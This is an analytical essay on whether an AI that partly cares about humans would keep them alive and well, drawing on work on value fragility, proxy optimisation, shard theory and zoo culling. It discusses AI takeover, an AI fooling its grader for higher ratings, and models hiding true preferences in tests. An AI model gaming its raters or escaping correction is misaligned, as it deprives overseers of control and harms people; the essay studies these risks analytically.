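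Christopher Grau argues that even an exact duplicate could not replace someone we love, because we love a particular person with whom we share a history. An AI might not feel this about anyone and still respect it in others. If it replaced only Leila, her mother would grieve, so an AI that wanted to prevent grief would leave Leila alone. But if it replaced everyone at once, nobody would be left to grieve. To protect people in that case, the AI would have to care about Leila's mother's wish for her daughter to live, and not only about her feelings.

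Nebel's own proposal comes closest to the care that people would want. Nebel holds that each person's good is a separate quantity, whereas some philosophers have thought of goodness as being like mass, which isn't lost when someone swaps one three-gram object for another. Leila's continued life is better for her than death. A new person gains nothing over never existing, because there would have been nobody to miss out. Some philosophers dispute this last claim, but if it is right, creating a happy stranger does not make up for killing Leila.

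On this proposal, a caretaker would preserve people when and because it was good for them. It would not keep Leila alive after her life had stopped being any good to her, and it would have no reason to stop her from changing. But Nebel is inclined to think that artworks, friendships and ecosystems can also matter for their own sakes. If humanity as a whole had a good of its own, separate from the good of its members, a caretaker might sometimes have to choose between the two.

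### What zoos do for a species

Zoos already choose between caring for individual animals and caring for the species. In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius, dissected him in front of visitors and fed him to its lions. According to a statement quoted in MPR News' *Copenhagen Zoo euthanizes giraffe despite online protest* (2014), the zoo did this because the European breeding programme already had plenty of giraffes with his genes and the zoo's herd had no place for him. The zoo turned down offers from other zoos and €500,000 from a private buyer.

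Bengt Holst, the zoo's scientific director, told National Geographic (2014) that the programme aimed to ensure a healthy giraffe population in European zoos, which meant that only unrelated giraffes should breed. He also said the most important thing was for animals to be healthy and live well, however long they lived. So the zoo cared much more about Marius's welfare than about whether he went on living.

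A month later, the zoo killed four lions. *Copenhagen Zoo Kills 4 Lions After Controversial Giraffe Death* (Dell'Amore, 2014) reported that the zoo was making way for a new male and wanted to keep two young females for the new pride. DW's *Giraffe killing defended* adds that the zoo killed the two older lions to mimic a natural change of generations, and the two younger ones because other lions in the pride would have killed them. The European Association of Zoos and Aquaria, the trade body for several hundred institutions, fully supported the decision to kill Marius.

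Tiergarten Nürnberg, Nuremberg's zoo, had 43 Guinea baboons in an enclosure designed for 25, and overcrowding was leading to more fights and bites. On 29 July 2025, it killed three adult males and nine adult females. In *Nuremberg Zoo reduces baboon group by culling them* (2025), the zoo explained that its legal duty to protect species required it to maintain healthy, breeding populations for decades in a limited space. It chose which animals to remove based on the group's age structure and sex ratio, how well trained each animal was, and whether a female was pregnant or nursing.

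The zoo could have sterilised the baboons years earlier and let the group shrink as its members died naturally. Tiergarten Nürnberg's *Baboon Population Management* (2025) says the zoo ruled out sterilising all of them because the population would then die out, and zoos need a reserve in case the species declines further in the wild. For the living baboons, sterilisation would probably have been much better than being shot. The zoo did also give a reason that concerned the animals themselves, which was that mating and raising young are central to a baboon's social life. It had tried temporary contraception too, but gave up in 2018 because treated females stayed infertile.

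Nuremberg's staff clearly cared about individual baboons too. They spent years looking for other homes and offered the animals free to about 1,300 institutions, but only two zoos had taken any since 2011, for a total of 16 animals. When the interests of particular baboons conflicted with the zoo's plan for the species, the zoo put the plan first. An AI that cared about both individual people and humanity could do the same.

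Many members of the public instead sided with the twelve individual baboons. A year later, prosecutors had received about 800 criminal complaints and no court had reached a verdict, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ein Jahr nach der Pavian-Tötung in Nürnberg* (2026). The people who were angry had probably never met a Guinea baboon, so their anger supports Christiano's view that concern for actual animals is common.

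Unlike the zoo, an AI would not be short of space, and people could tell it that they wanted to live. But care for a kind has harmed people as well as animals. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws meant to improve the population. Many of them could say what they wanted, but officials overruled them.

### What training would favour

A language model's training gives reasons to expect either kind of care. Human writing is full of grief for particular people, and hardly anyone writes that a new birth makes up for a murder. Laws, religions and novels nearly all treat a killing as a wrong to the person killed. Developers also train models to refuse to help with violence, even when it would leave the world with happier people. If an AI learned its care mainly from these sources, it would probably see replacing people as killing them.

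The same writing contains a great deal about saving humanity, the survival of the species and the good of future generations. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and "all of humanity" could describe happier replacements as well as it describes the people now alive. An AI's idea of what counts as human could also shift. A commenter on *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* suggested that an AI which went on learning might conclude that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to some artificial minds too. It could then satisfy its care for humanity with minds that took fewer resources to maintain than people do.

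Training on conversations might produce something in between. A model talks to millions of users, most of them briefly, and its developers reward it for helping whoever is there. A hotel receptionist may be sincerely kind to every guest without wondering where last week's guests have gone. Similarly, a model trained this way might care about the current user as an individual but treat "the user" as a position that anyone could fill. Some chatbots now keep notes that help them recognise returning users, but these notes are usually stored outside the network that training shapes, so they may do little to make the model care whether a particular user comes back.

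None of this shows which kind of care a model has. Soares, Christiano, Habryka and Greenblatt argued from human psychology and from guesses about how minds change as they reflect, not from tests of AI systems. Researchers have measured how models trade some people's lives against others', but a choice between two groups of living people cannot show whether a model cares about those people or about humanity as a kind. A better test would make the model choose between living people and the same number of new people. For example, the model might control a damaged spaceship with enough power either to wake a thousand sleeping passengers or to grow a thousand embryos into people who would be somewhat happier than the passengers. The experimenters could then raise the embryos' expected happiness until the model switched to growing them.

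They would also need to disguise the choice as part of some routine task, such as allocating power between two sections of the ship. A model that had read many stories about murder would know which answer people approve of, and might give it whether or not it cared about the passengers.

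## Why can a nearly right value lead to a bad outcome?

Suppose an AI cares about Leila herself, would never replace her with someone happier, and has learned everything that makes her life good except one thing. Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that one such omission could lose almost everything of value, so the life this AI gives Leila might be far from the best it could provide.

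One of Yudkowsky's examples is a mind that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same best day for ever. Carlsmith lists two more. A mind that did not value contact with reality might put everyone into experience machines, and one that did not value consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything. Yudkowsky was writing about everything a mind values, but the same worry applies to an AI's care for humans alone. Even if the AI wants many other things from distant galaxies, it will still look for whatever best satisfies its care within the small share of resources it sets aside for people.

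In ordinary life, care that left out novelty would do little harm. If a friend planned Leila's holidays and gave no thought to variety, he still wouldn't take her to the same beach every day for a year, because she would soon be bored and he wants her to enjoy herself. But an AI that could edit her memory could find the day she enjoyed most, perhaps the day her school opened, and have her relive it every day, erasing it from her memory each night so that she enjoyed it just as much the next morning. If the AI cared about her enjoyment but didn't favour new days over old ones, it would prefer this to any varied life, because every other day would be slightly less enjoyable.

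Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the things he would most want an alien species to share with us. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, though, so an AI would have to learn which repetitions bother people. If it had learned only that no two days should be identical, it could repaint someone's kitchen every night and keep the rest of each day the same.

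Leila's friend and the AI make the same mistake, but the AI can choose from far more outcomes. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. Among the lives people have lived, two similar values mostly rise and fall together. An AI searching a much larger range will pick the outcome that scores highest on its own values, where the two values may be unrelated. Carlsmith says this reasoning is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares the values to train lines around San Francisco that share a route through the city and then end on opposite sides of the map.

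Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two values lead to different outcomes. Several mathematical models are attempts to explain this.

### What happens to whatever the AI leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of features that people want more of. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. The AI pursues a proxy, a stand-in for what people value that includes only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI keeps changing the world to score higher on its proxy until the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level.

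The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the AI's proxy omits self-rule, and people still have a little of it in the final state. The AI could take some away without lowering anything it cares about, then use the freed resources to raise something it does care about, such as comfort. The new state would score higher on the proxy, so the old one cannot have been the final state.

The AI could reduce self-rule without disliking it, because self-rule would often get in the way of comfort. When Leila moves to the coast to open a school that will probably fail, she uses resources and makes herself less comfortable. The theorem does not apply to an omitted feature that uses no resources, and the AI would have no reason to reduce it.

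Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its overall value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but its designers tell the system to pursue only the first two. In their simulation, overall value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same thing eventually happened whichever two of the four the system pursued.

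A smaller example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes it easier to see how much people could lose. Neth's two features are happiness and beauty, but they could equally be comfort, *x*, and self-rule, *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, and neither can fall below 0. The limit on resources is

2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20

so each extra unit of comfort takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best an AI could do is to give people 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that valued only comfort would raise it to 4.25 and let self-rule fall to 0, for a total of 4.25.

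Whether people would be worse off than before depends on where they started. If they had 3 of each, worth 6, they lose more than a quarter of that value, but if they had 2 of each, worth 4, they gain slightly. A family in a prosperous democracy might be in the first position, while a family going hungry under a dictator might be in the second or a worse one.

### Omitting something or weighing it wrongly

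An AI could also value self-rule but give it too little weight. Using the same resource limit, we can work out what AIs with different weights would choose:

| Weight on comfort compared with self-rule | Comfort | Self-rule | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Three to one | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| Ten to one | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| Nineteen to one or more, or comfort alone | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

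An AI that weighs comfort three times too heavily is quite wrong about what people value, but people lose only 6 per cent of the best total. If the AI leaves out self-rule, they lose 36 per cent. The first unit of self-rule takes only a twentieth of the resources, so an AI that gives self-rule any reasonable weight will provide that unit. Going from 4 units of comfort to 5 would take sixteen times as much as the first unit of self-rule.

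Yudkowsky's examples all involve values that leave something out. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, with the point that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different from ours. The examples are good evidence about what happens when a value leaves out consciousness or novelty, but much weaker evidence about an AI that wants people to be a little too comfortable.

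Yudkowsky has also claimed, more generally, that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting futures would fall off rapidly. But a small change in a text can change its meaning a lot, as when "do not wake her" becomes "do now wake her". So even if he is right about altered bytes, we might learn little from that about AIs whose idea of happiness differs slightly in meaning.

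Caring more strongly would be an inefficient way to make up for leaving out something people value. An AI that valued only comfort would need about five times the resources to bring people up to 6.64. An AI that could spare a billionth of the universe might have enough, but this would work only because the example lets comfort make up for missing self-rule.

If we multiply the two features instead of adding them, comfort can no longer make up for missing self-rule. The AI that omits self-rule therefore achieves nothing, however many resources it spends, while the AI that weighs comfort three to one over self-rule still achieves 82 per cent of the best possible value. Yudkowsky's claim that losing one value can ruin the future makes most sense if some human values combine in this way. Consciousness probably does, since comfort is worth nothing to someone who cannot feel it. It is less clear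 whether self-rule does, since people still rated happy lives like Jenny's quite highly even though she lacked the career she had wanted.

Several incomplete values can sometimes make up for one another. Suppose one part of an AI's care favours only comfort and another part, with equal influence, favours only self-rule. Together they favour *x* + *y*, so the AI chooses the best outcome, although neither part alone would have led it to do so. This could matter in practice because shard theory predicts that a mind will learn many separate influences on its decisions. But the combination still leaves out any feature that every part omits. If everyone in the AI's training could always refuse its help, every part of its care might omit the power to refuse.

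Two AIs with these incomplete values could also reach the best outcome if they had to agree on one arrangement for everybody. But if they divided the population between them, half of humanity would be comfortable but powerless, and the other half free but destitute.

### How far can value fall?

Self-rule cannot fall below 0 in Neth's example, and this protects people. Suppose it could fall to −10, which might represent an AI that controlled people's thoughts as well as their actions. An AI that valued only comfort would lower self-rule from 0 to −10 to gain just 0.07 units of comfort, and people would end up with a total of about −5.7.

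The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers cases like this. It has a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of value, the set of states that are at least that good and that the resources allow, ignoring any lower limits on the features, includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. They prove that under this condition, and only under it, every proxy that omits a feature will eventually push true value below any given level, provided that the omitted feature can fall far enough.

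Neth thinks compactness is too weak because it does not guarantee that people lose anything. The example satisfies it, yet people who start with 2 of each end up slightly better off. Neth also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level. People who believe there is a limit to how bad things can get could still suffer under an AI that ignored self-rule, but the theorem would not apply to them.

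Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible world contains more than the minimum of at least one thing the AI's proxy omits. An AI that pursues its proxy to the end will then miss the best outcome, although it may still improve on the present. Under Actual Balance, people already have more than the minimum of something the proxy omits, and any world with only the minimum of it would be worse than the present. The AI will then eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start. Actual Balance holds for people who start with 3 of each, because the present is worth 6 and no world without self-rule is worth more than 4.25. It fails for people who start with 2 of each.

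We could also use Actual Balance to ask Leila about the danger: would any comfort an AI could actually provide make up for losing all say in her own life? If she would refuse every such offer after thinking it through, an AI that omits self-rule will make her worse off by her own standards. Others might accept, just as some people would enter Nozick's machine, so the same AI could be a disaster for Leila but an improvement for her neighbour.

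All these results assume that the AI always wants people to have a little more of whatever its proxy includes. A care with a weight of only a billionth cannot be quite like this, because it keeps people alive only if a small amount of resources can fully satisfy it. Suppose 3 units of comfort are enough. The AI then has no reason to take away self-rule to provide more comfort, but it would still rather use its resources for its other goals. Keeping people at 3 units each of comfort and self-rule takes 16 units of resources, while keeping them at 3 units of comfort with no self-rule takes only 9. The AI would therefore choose the second, and people would end up with a total of 3, which is less than they would get from an AI that always wanted them to have more comfort.

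But letting people run their own lives may take fewer resources than doing it for them. If so, an AI trying to save resources would let them, even though it placed no value on their autonomy.

### Right about almost everything

An AI might also omit nothing but misjudge a few outcomes. Cross and colleagues study this in two of their three frameworks. The first has a finite list of outcomes, as in their railway example. If people regard some outcomes as perfect, an AI has to make more mistakes before it is certain to bring about the worst one. It must misjudge every perfect outcome, since it might otherwise choose one, and at least one other outcome. With 1,000 outcomes, of which people consider 50 perfect, that means at least 51 mistakes. So people are better protected if many different futures would fully satisfy them than if none would.

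The second framework has a continuous range of outcomes, such as all the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Training guarantees that the AI's ratings are within some tolerance of people's for all but a small share of outcomes. Cross and colleagues prove that an AI can meet this guarantee and still bring about the outcome people like least, however small the tolerance and the share. They construct such an AI's values by adding to people's own a thin spike that raises the rating to the maximum at exactly the worst outcome. The spike can be as thin as necessary, so a test that sampled outcomes at random would almost certainly miss it.

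A thin spike makes little difference until the AI optimises strongly. In one of the paper's models of optimisation, each outcome has a starting probability. The AI multiplies this by *e*<sup>*kv*</sup>, where *v* is its rating of the outcome and *k* is its power, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the spike covers a millionth of all outcomes, and the AI rates these at 1 and everything else at 0.9. The outcome then falls in the spike about 2 per cent of the time when *k* = 100, about half the time when *k* = 138, and more than 99 per cent of the time when *k* = 200. An AI that was gaining power could therefore treat people well for a long time and then quite suddenly stop, even though its values had not changed.

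An AI with a spike is right about nearly every outcome but badly wrong about a few. Much less could go wrong if its errors were small everywhere. If its ratings never differed from people's by more than 0.05, at worst it would rate its own favourite outcome 0.05 too high and people's favourite 0.05 too low, so people would lose at most 0.1. But nobody can check every outcome. Testing a sample can show that an AI is usually right, but it cannot rule out a large error elsewhere.

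Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike they construct is not particularly natural. A language model also seems unlikely to make this error, because people write a great deal about the things they most fear. It seems more likely to make a large error about an arrangement that nobody has lived through or described, which people might find dreadful or only disappointing.

The third framework addresses Neth's point that the earlier model covered only proxies that leave something out. Here the AI values every feature that people value and always wants more of each, but it trades them off differently than people do. Cross and colleagues prove that, among the outcomes where raising any feature would lower another, some AI of this kind would choose the one people like least. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction.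 With the wrong trade-off, it would serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The theorem is fairly reassuring when applied to comfort and self-rule. The worst of these outcomes have all of one and none of the other, and each is worth 4.25. An AI that valued both could therefore never do worse than 4.25, and if it used simple weights, it would do that badly only if it overrated one by a factor of at least nineteen. It would never choose the outcome with no comfort and no self-rule. Cross and colleagues show that such an AI can end up at the very worst outcome only if the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape.

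Like the railway theorem, these results prove only that a bad proxy is possible. Cross and colleagues say that assuming training favours simple values is not enough to estimate how likely one is, because simplicity depends on the language we use to describe things. "Comfort" is one word in English but might take millions of lines of computer code. We can make any set of values as probable or improbable as we like by choosing a suitable language, so we would first have to find out which things are simple for the kind of network that developers train.

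### How much would an AI have to know?

Another approach is to measure how much an AI must know about people's values before it can safely optimise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins by comparing a humanoid robot with random, untrained behaviour to a superintelligent robot with a random goal. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second rearranges the world to suit its goal, and the result is probably terrible. The paper sets a safety threshold between these two outcomes and counts anything worse than the threshold as a catastrophe.

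They prove that to stay above the threshold, the AI's goal must contain at least this much information about what people value:

bits needed ≥ *D* / *p*

*D* is larger when safe outcomes are rarer, because picking one out takes more information. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, and *p* is the highest of these chances. Dividing by *p* matters because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the AI needs a long list of alternatives.

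Suppose a random goal leads to outcomes worth about a millionth of the best, and the threshold is half of the best. *D* is then about 9 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the AI's goal needs at least nine billion bits of information, or just over a gigabyte. No one could write that much by hand, but developers already train language models on thousands of times as much text. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figures to be far larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they say, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the AI might need millions or billions of outcomes.

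The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An AI that learned Leila hates being locked in her kitchen would have no idea whether she would mind being locked in her bedroom. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which the AI generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. The formula is the same, except that *p* now refers to groups. They argue that *p* might hardly change, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, the others probably are too.

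This still leaves out principles that apply across groups. A rule against shutting people in covers kitchens, prisons and sealed habitats in orbit. A goal defined by what people would endorse covers every outcome, at least in principle, and takes only a few words to state. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of one another, which excludes any short rule that could identify the good ones. The theorem is a good reason not to teach an AI human values as a list, but gives much less reason to think that an AI which had learned the right general idea would need terabytes of further detail.

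Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the AI's goal is allowed to contain, there is some goal within that limit that, with a moderate amount of optimisation, will do better on average than the best untrained behaviour. The only condition is that some of the best untrained behaviours might turn out better than others. Like the other theorems, this is an existence proof and gives no method for finding the right goal or amount of optimisation.

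Neth's example shows why stopping early can help. If people start with 2 each of comfort and self-rule, the AI has resources to spare, and it can raise comfort to 4 without reducing self-rule. This brings the total from 4 to 6. After that, it can add comfort only by reducing self-rule, and if it continues to the end, the total falls back to 4.25. If people start with 3 of each, the AI can raise the total to 6.58 before it has to reduce self-rule. That is almost the best possible total, even though the AI does not value self-rule at all.

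Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI keeps every omitted feature unchanged and values the others as people do, any gain by its own measure is also a gain for people. They also show that people can keep benefiting if the AI's proxy is regularly replaced with a better one and the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth suggests the simpler remedy of stopping the AI when things start to get worse. These last two remedies require people to be able to correct the AI or switch it off, which they couldn't do after a takeover. An AI might stop early on its own, but that depends on how it makes decisions, which these theorems take as given.

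### Other people's values

The general argument for fragility applies to people as well as machines. If strongly optimising any slightly different value leads to a nearly worthless future, other people's values should be dangerous too. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in experience machines, and by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future if they controlled it. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike in many ways, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would empty it. Even people who cared only about pleasure might define it slightly differently and find one another's ideal universes worthless.

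If this reasoning held, Carlsmith says, nobody could trust anyone else with the future. They could not even trust their own future selves, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values a little. He rejects this conclusion and thinks that a great many humans would do much better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips.

One could reply that people would all agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If it were true, reflection might also improve some AIs' care for people when that care started out slightly wrong. But an AI could also start out close to human values and move away from them, and the theorems don't establish which is more likely.

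Another reply is that other people would be dangerous with unlimited power. This is a common view, and most constitutions limit the power of even the most popular leaders. Still, few of us would expect Leila's mother to make the world worthless if she ruled it. If she would do much better than that, a value does not have to match ours exactly to avoid such an outcome, and we should ask what she gets right.

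One plausible answer is that she leaves very little out. She might worry too much about people's safety and too little about their freedom. But she knows what it is like to be bored, lied to or overruled, so she would give some weight to avoiding each. In Neth's example, giving values the wrong weight did far less harm than leaving one out.

However, humans do not all value the same things. Carlsmith's friends leave contact with reality out of what they value, and some philosophers would enter Nozick's experience machine. Carlsmith also points out that many people want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and such people would be poor guardians of everyone else. No one has ever been able to edit other people's memories or redesign their brains. We trust Leila's mother because of how she behaves with the few options she has, and developers can observe an AI only while its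 options are similarly limited, before it takes over.

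## Would a learned caring value be pushed to its extreme at all?

Leila's mother values kindness, and some acts give her a stronger sense of having been kind than others. A drug, or a hundred actors pretending to be grateful, might give her the strongest sense of all. She doesn't look for either, because when she wants to be kind she thinks about Leila or the neighbours, not about how kind she feels.

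The proofs that a nearly right value can end in disaster mostly concern an AI that searches for whatever scores highest on its own measure. Shard theorists doubt that training would produce such an AI. They think a trained mind, which they call an actor, does the kind of thing that earned it reward before. It need not contain a grader, a part that scores possible plans and whose score the rest of the mind tries to raise. If they are right, an AI's care for people could be slightly wrong without the AI looking for the cases where that care is most wrong.

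### Two ways to make a child work hard

Turner argued for this in 2022 with a story about a mother whose son is messing about at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first child value-child and the second evaluation-child.

At first both boys behave. Evaluation-child plans each day by imagining how his mother would rate different plans and choosing the one she would rate highest. As he gets cleverer, he finds flaws in her judgement. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that keep him near the teacher rate slightly higher, and he works a little less. Eventually he discovers that the mother he imagines would rate a plan at ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine, if it has him write certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63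 degrees, so he no longer has any reason to do schoolwork.

Value-child arrives at school, where his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through his maths lesson and learn less, so he brings up a homework problem and starts walking away. He isn't trying to find a plan that he or anyone else would rate highly. If the scribbles occurred to him, he would reject them because they involve no work.

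Evaluation-child suffers from an extreme form of the optimiser's curse. Anyone who rates options imperfectly and picks the top-rated one tends to pick one they have overrated, and comparing more options makes this worse. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors in their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The top-rated of three plans is then overrated by about 0.8 points on average, the top-rated of a hundred by 2.5, and the top-rated of a million by 4.9. Errors like these are tolerable. Turner says he might pass over the best of three research projects because he was grumpy when he considered it, but he doesn't expect that mistake to be fatal. The scribbles, however, get their high rating from a rare and enormous error, which is the kind evaluation-child searches for.

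Turner thinks an AI that wanted a high rating would try to fool the rater however simple the task was. It would have as much reason to do so if it were rated on planting flowers as if it were rated on making people happy. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that an actor of similar intelligence can't fool.

This counts against one version of the idea that an AI could care about people by aiming at whatever they would endorse. An AI motivated only to bring about futures people would rate highly would be like evaluation-child, with all of humanity in place of the mother. It would do better to care about Leila herself and ask her opinion for that reason, because then it would have no reason to prefer one answer to another.

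Training can also produce graders. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, trains a network to estimate how good a position is, then searches for moves that lead to high estimates. A reader sympathetic to shard theory answered that reinforcement learning seldom produces a system that thinks mainly about its grader rather than, say, about putting pressure on the opponent's queen. But if the network badly overrated some odd position, the search would still tend to steer towards it. An AI can therefore suffer from the optimiser's curse just by comparing enough plans, even if it doesn't want a high score.

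How many plans an AI must consider before it finds one that exploits a serious flaw in its care for people depends on where the plans come from. If one random plan in a trillion did so, someone who considered a hundred random plans a day would come across one about every 27 million years, while an AI that considered a trillion a second would come across one every second. But minds do not produce plans at random. Pope told AXRP that people who want to get someone's mother out of a burning building think first of a fire crew, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. He regards both this bias in what comes to mind and the ability to compare plans afterwards as parts of human values.

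Filan objected that people also think first of whatever is familiar or easy, which has little to do with values. Pope agreed that the two are mixed together, and said that values differ from such habits mostly in that we and other people endorse them. An AI that learned from human writing might pick up both the values and the habits. It would then seldom think of monstrous plans in situations like those people have written about, but running the world after a takeover might not be like any of them.

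### How rough can a value be?

Turner argues that it makes little sense to talk of maximising a value such as a liking for sweets, because nothing in the brain stores a number to be increased. Turner describes the liking as thousands of small influences on what someone does. One makes her reach for sweets she can see, another makes her plan to get some when she is hungry, and another makes her mouth water when she hears the word "sweets". If she lost the last of these, she would still like sweets and wouldn't start filling her house with something that resembled them. Similarly, a pupil who cares slightly more about marks and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school.

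One critic asked why the mother wouldn't end up with an almost-value-child instead. Such a boy might value challenging work, sign up for harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse marks. Another critic imagined an AI that valued both diamonds and "liemonds", which people consider worthless. The AI could avoid being fooled about how many of each it had made and still fill the universe with liemonds and be satisfied. Neither the boy nor the AI makes a mistake by their own standards.

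In an earlier exchange with Turner, someone had argued similarly that an AI acting on its shards would, from a human point of view, be searching for where those shards differed most from what people want. Turner replied that if his child liked mocha and he liked latte, the child would not be searching for drinks they disagreed about. He accepted that an AI that valued only paperclips would choose plans terrible for people.

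An AI that wants people to be comfortable but has never learned to value their self-rule falls somewhere between the child and the paperclip-maker. It doesn't seek to take power from people, but their power will sometimes interfere with making them comfortable. Turner once sketched a planner that starts from doing nothing, repeatedly thinks of five possible changes, adopts one if it serves the planner's values, and stops when it can think of no improvement. It would be very unlikely to land on a single bizarre outcome that it had overrated. But it works much like the AI in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, which keeps making changes that raise its proxy until none are left. If each small loss of self-rule allowed a little more comfort, Turner's planner could remove all of people's self-rule in steps that each looked sensible.

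Shard theory therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI would pursue a rare, huge error in its care, but much weaker reason to doubt that it would trade away something its care left out. It might still stop trading early, because many shards are active only in certain situations. For example, someone who has eaten enough sweets stops planning to get more. Similarly, care that became active when people were in trouble would do nothing once they were out of it, so it would never push comfort to an extreme. The AI could then turn to its other goals.

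### An AI that prevents deaths and does nothing else for people

In *Pessimistic Shard Theory* (2023), Garrett Baker, who had worked with Turner on the argument about the two children, accepts for the sake of argument that human-like values will have some influence on what a trained AI does. This worries him, because an AI that cared partly about people would keep them around, and most of what it could then do to them is bad. He therefore thinks partial care would make people more likely to survive in a condition they hated.

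When a reader doubted this, Baker gave the example of a superintelligent AI with three shards. The first prevents a death when someone is about to die, the second makes diamonds when it can, and the third gains power when it can. The AI notices that it could make more diamonds and gain more power by cutting off everyone's arms and legs. People would also be less likely to die, since they could no longer get into fights or jump off bridges. All three shards favour the plan, and the AI has no shard that responds to whether people will be happy afterwards, so it carries the plan out.

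The AI's care for people is not optimised at all in this example. It is active only when someone is about to die, and it favours the plan because the plan prevents deaths. Stronger care would not help, because an AI that gave a million times more weight to preventing deaths would have even more reason to remove people's limbs.

The example depends on the AI having only three shards. An AI that learned from human writing would surely have many more, including several that opposed mutilation. The danger is more serious for things people seldom write about because they have never had to defend them. For example, an AI with many reasons to leave Leila's legs alone might still have no reason to let her decide which neighbours she talks to.

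Baker also argued that people do terrible things out of partial care. His best example is people who won't let a dying parent be killed but don't care enough to put the parent above their work or leisure, so they send the parent to a hospice or nursing home. His other examples included rent ceilings and national borders. One reader objected that none of these, hospices included, has an obviously better alternative, and Baker agreed that the examples were poor. He feared that an AI would have similarly shallow scruples. It might ruin its clothes to pull a child out of a pond, but later keep that child alive through any amount of agony.

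### Would a cleverer AI see its mistake?

One reader of *Pessimistic Shard Theory* thought that most of the harm in Baker's examples came from failing to foresee consequences, and that smarter and better-informed people would avoid much of it. This is probably true of a daughter who believes her father's nursing home treats him kindly. If she learned that the staff neglected him, she would move him. But a daughter who already knew about the neglect, and left him there to keep her evenings free, would not change her mind if she became smarter. The AI that removes people's limbs is like the second daughter, because it predicts exactly what will happen and does not object.

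The same reader gave an example that weakens the objection. Wild animals suffer horribly, and many people who know this are quite comfortable with it. The reader thought it plausible that we wouldn't want to intervene even if we could.

Others thought Baker was worrying about the wrong things. One wrote that an AI that advanced could end hunger and disease, and that if people still suffered from boredom or dread, its values would not be at fault. Another said that if an AI's opposition to euthanasia were the main problem left, we would already be out of danger. Both comments seem right about an AI that cares about preventing suffering as well as death. They don't apply to one that cares only about preventing death, because it could cure every fatal disease and leave painful but nonfatal ones untreated.

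Baker guessed that the chance of lasting, widespread suffering would be 40 per cent if a random human became a god, but perhaps 5 per cent if that person's informed preferences determined what happened instead. These guesses suggest that Baker expects reflection to remove most of the danger in a human ruler, who would already know what it is like to have legs and want to keep them.

### What reflection does to a shard

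People do not always wait for their habits to be triggered. A critic of Turner imagines the "value-child", a child who values hard work, moving to a tropical island during a pandemic. His lessons are recorded, he can hear the sea outside, and his grandmother bakes cakes all day and never tells him off. The habits that kept him working at school, such as walking away from talk about games, are now useless. But he can notice that he values hard work, make it an explicit goal, and plan for distractions he has never met before.

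The critic thinks people are most effective when they do this, and that a superintelligent AI would do it for all its values. An explicit goal is also much easier to maximise than a set of habits. Someone who has always been a good friend, cheered people up and refused to kill might decide that these habits all amount to increasing happiness, and then do something dreadful to increase it.

A defender of shard theory replied that the boy adopts his new goal only because his existing values lead him to. They also doubted that many children with kind habits lose them on discovering moral philosophy. They added that even self-described utilitarians make nearly all their decisions from the same everyday feelings as before, and would be anxious at the thought of losing them. Turner similarly argues that an AI that cared about diamonds would avoid any line of thought it foresaw would trick it into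 making fewer, much as a recovering gambler stays out of casinos.

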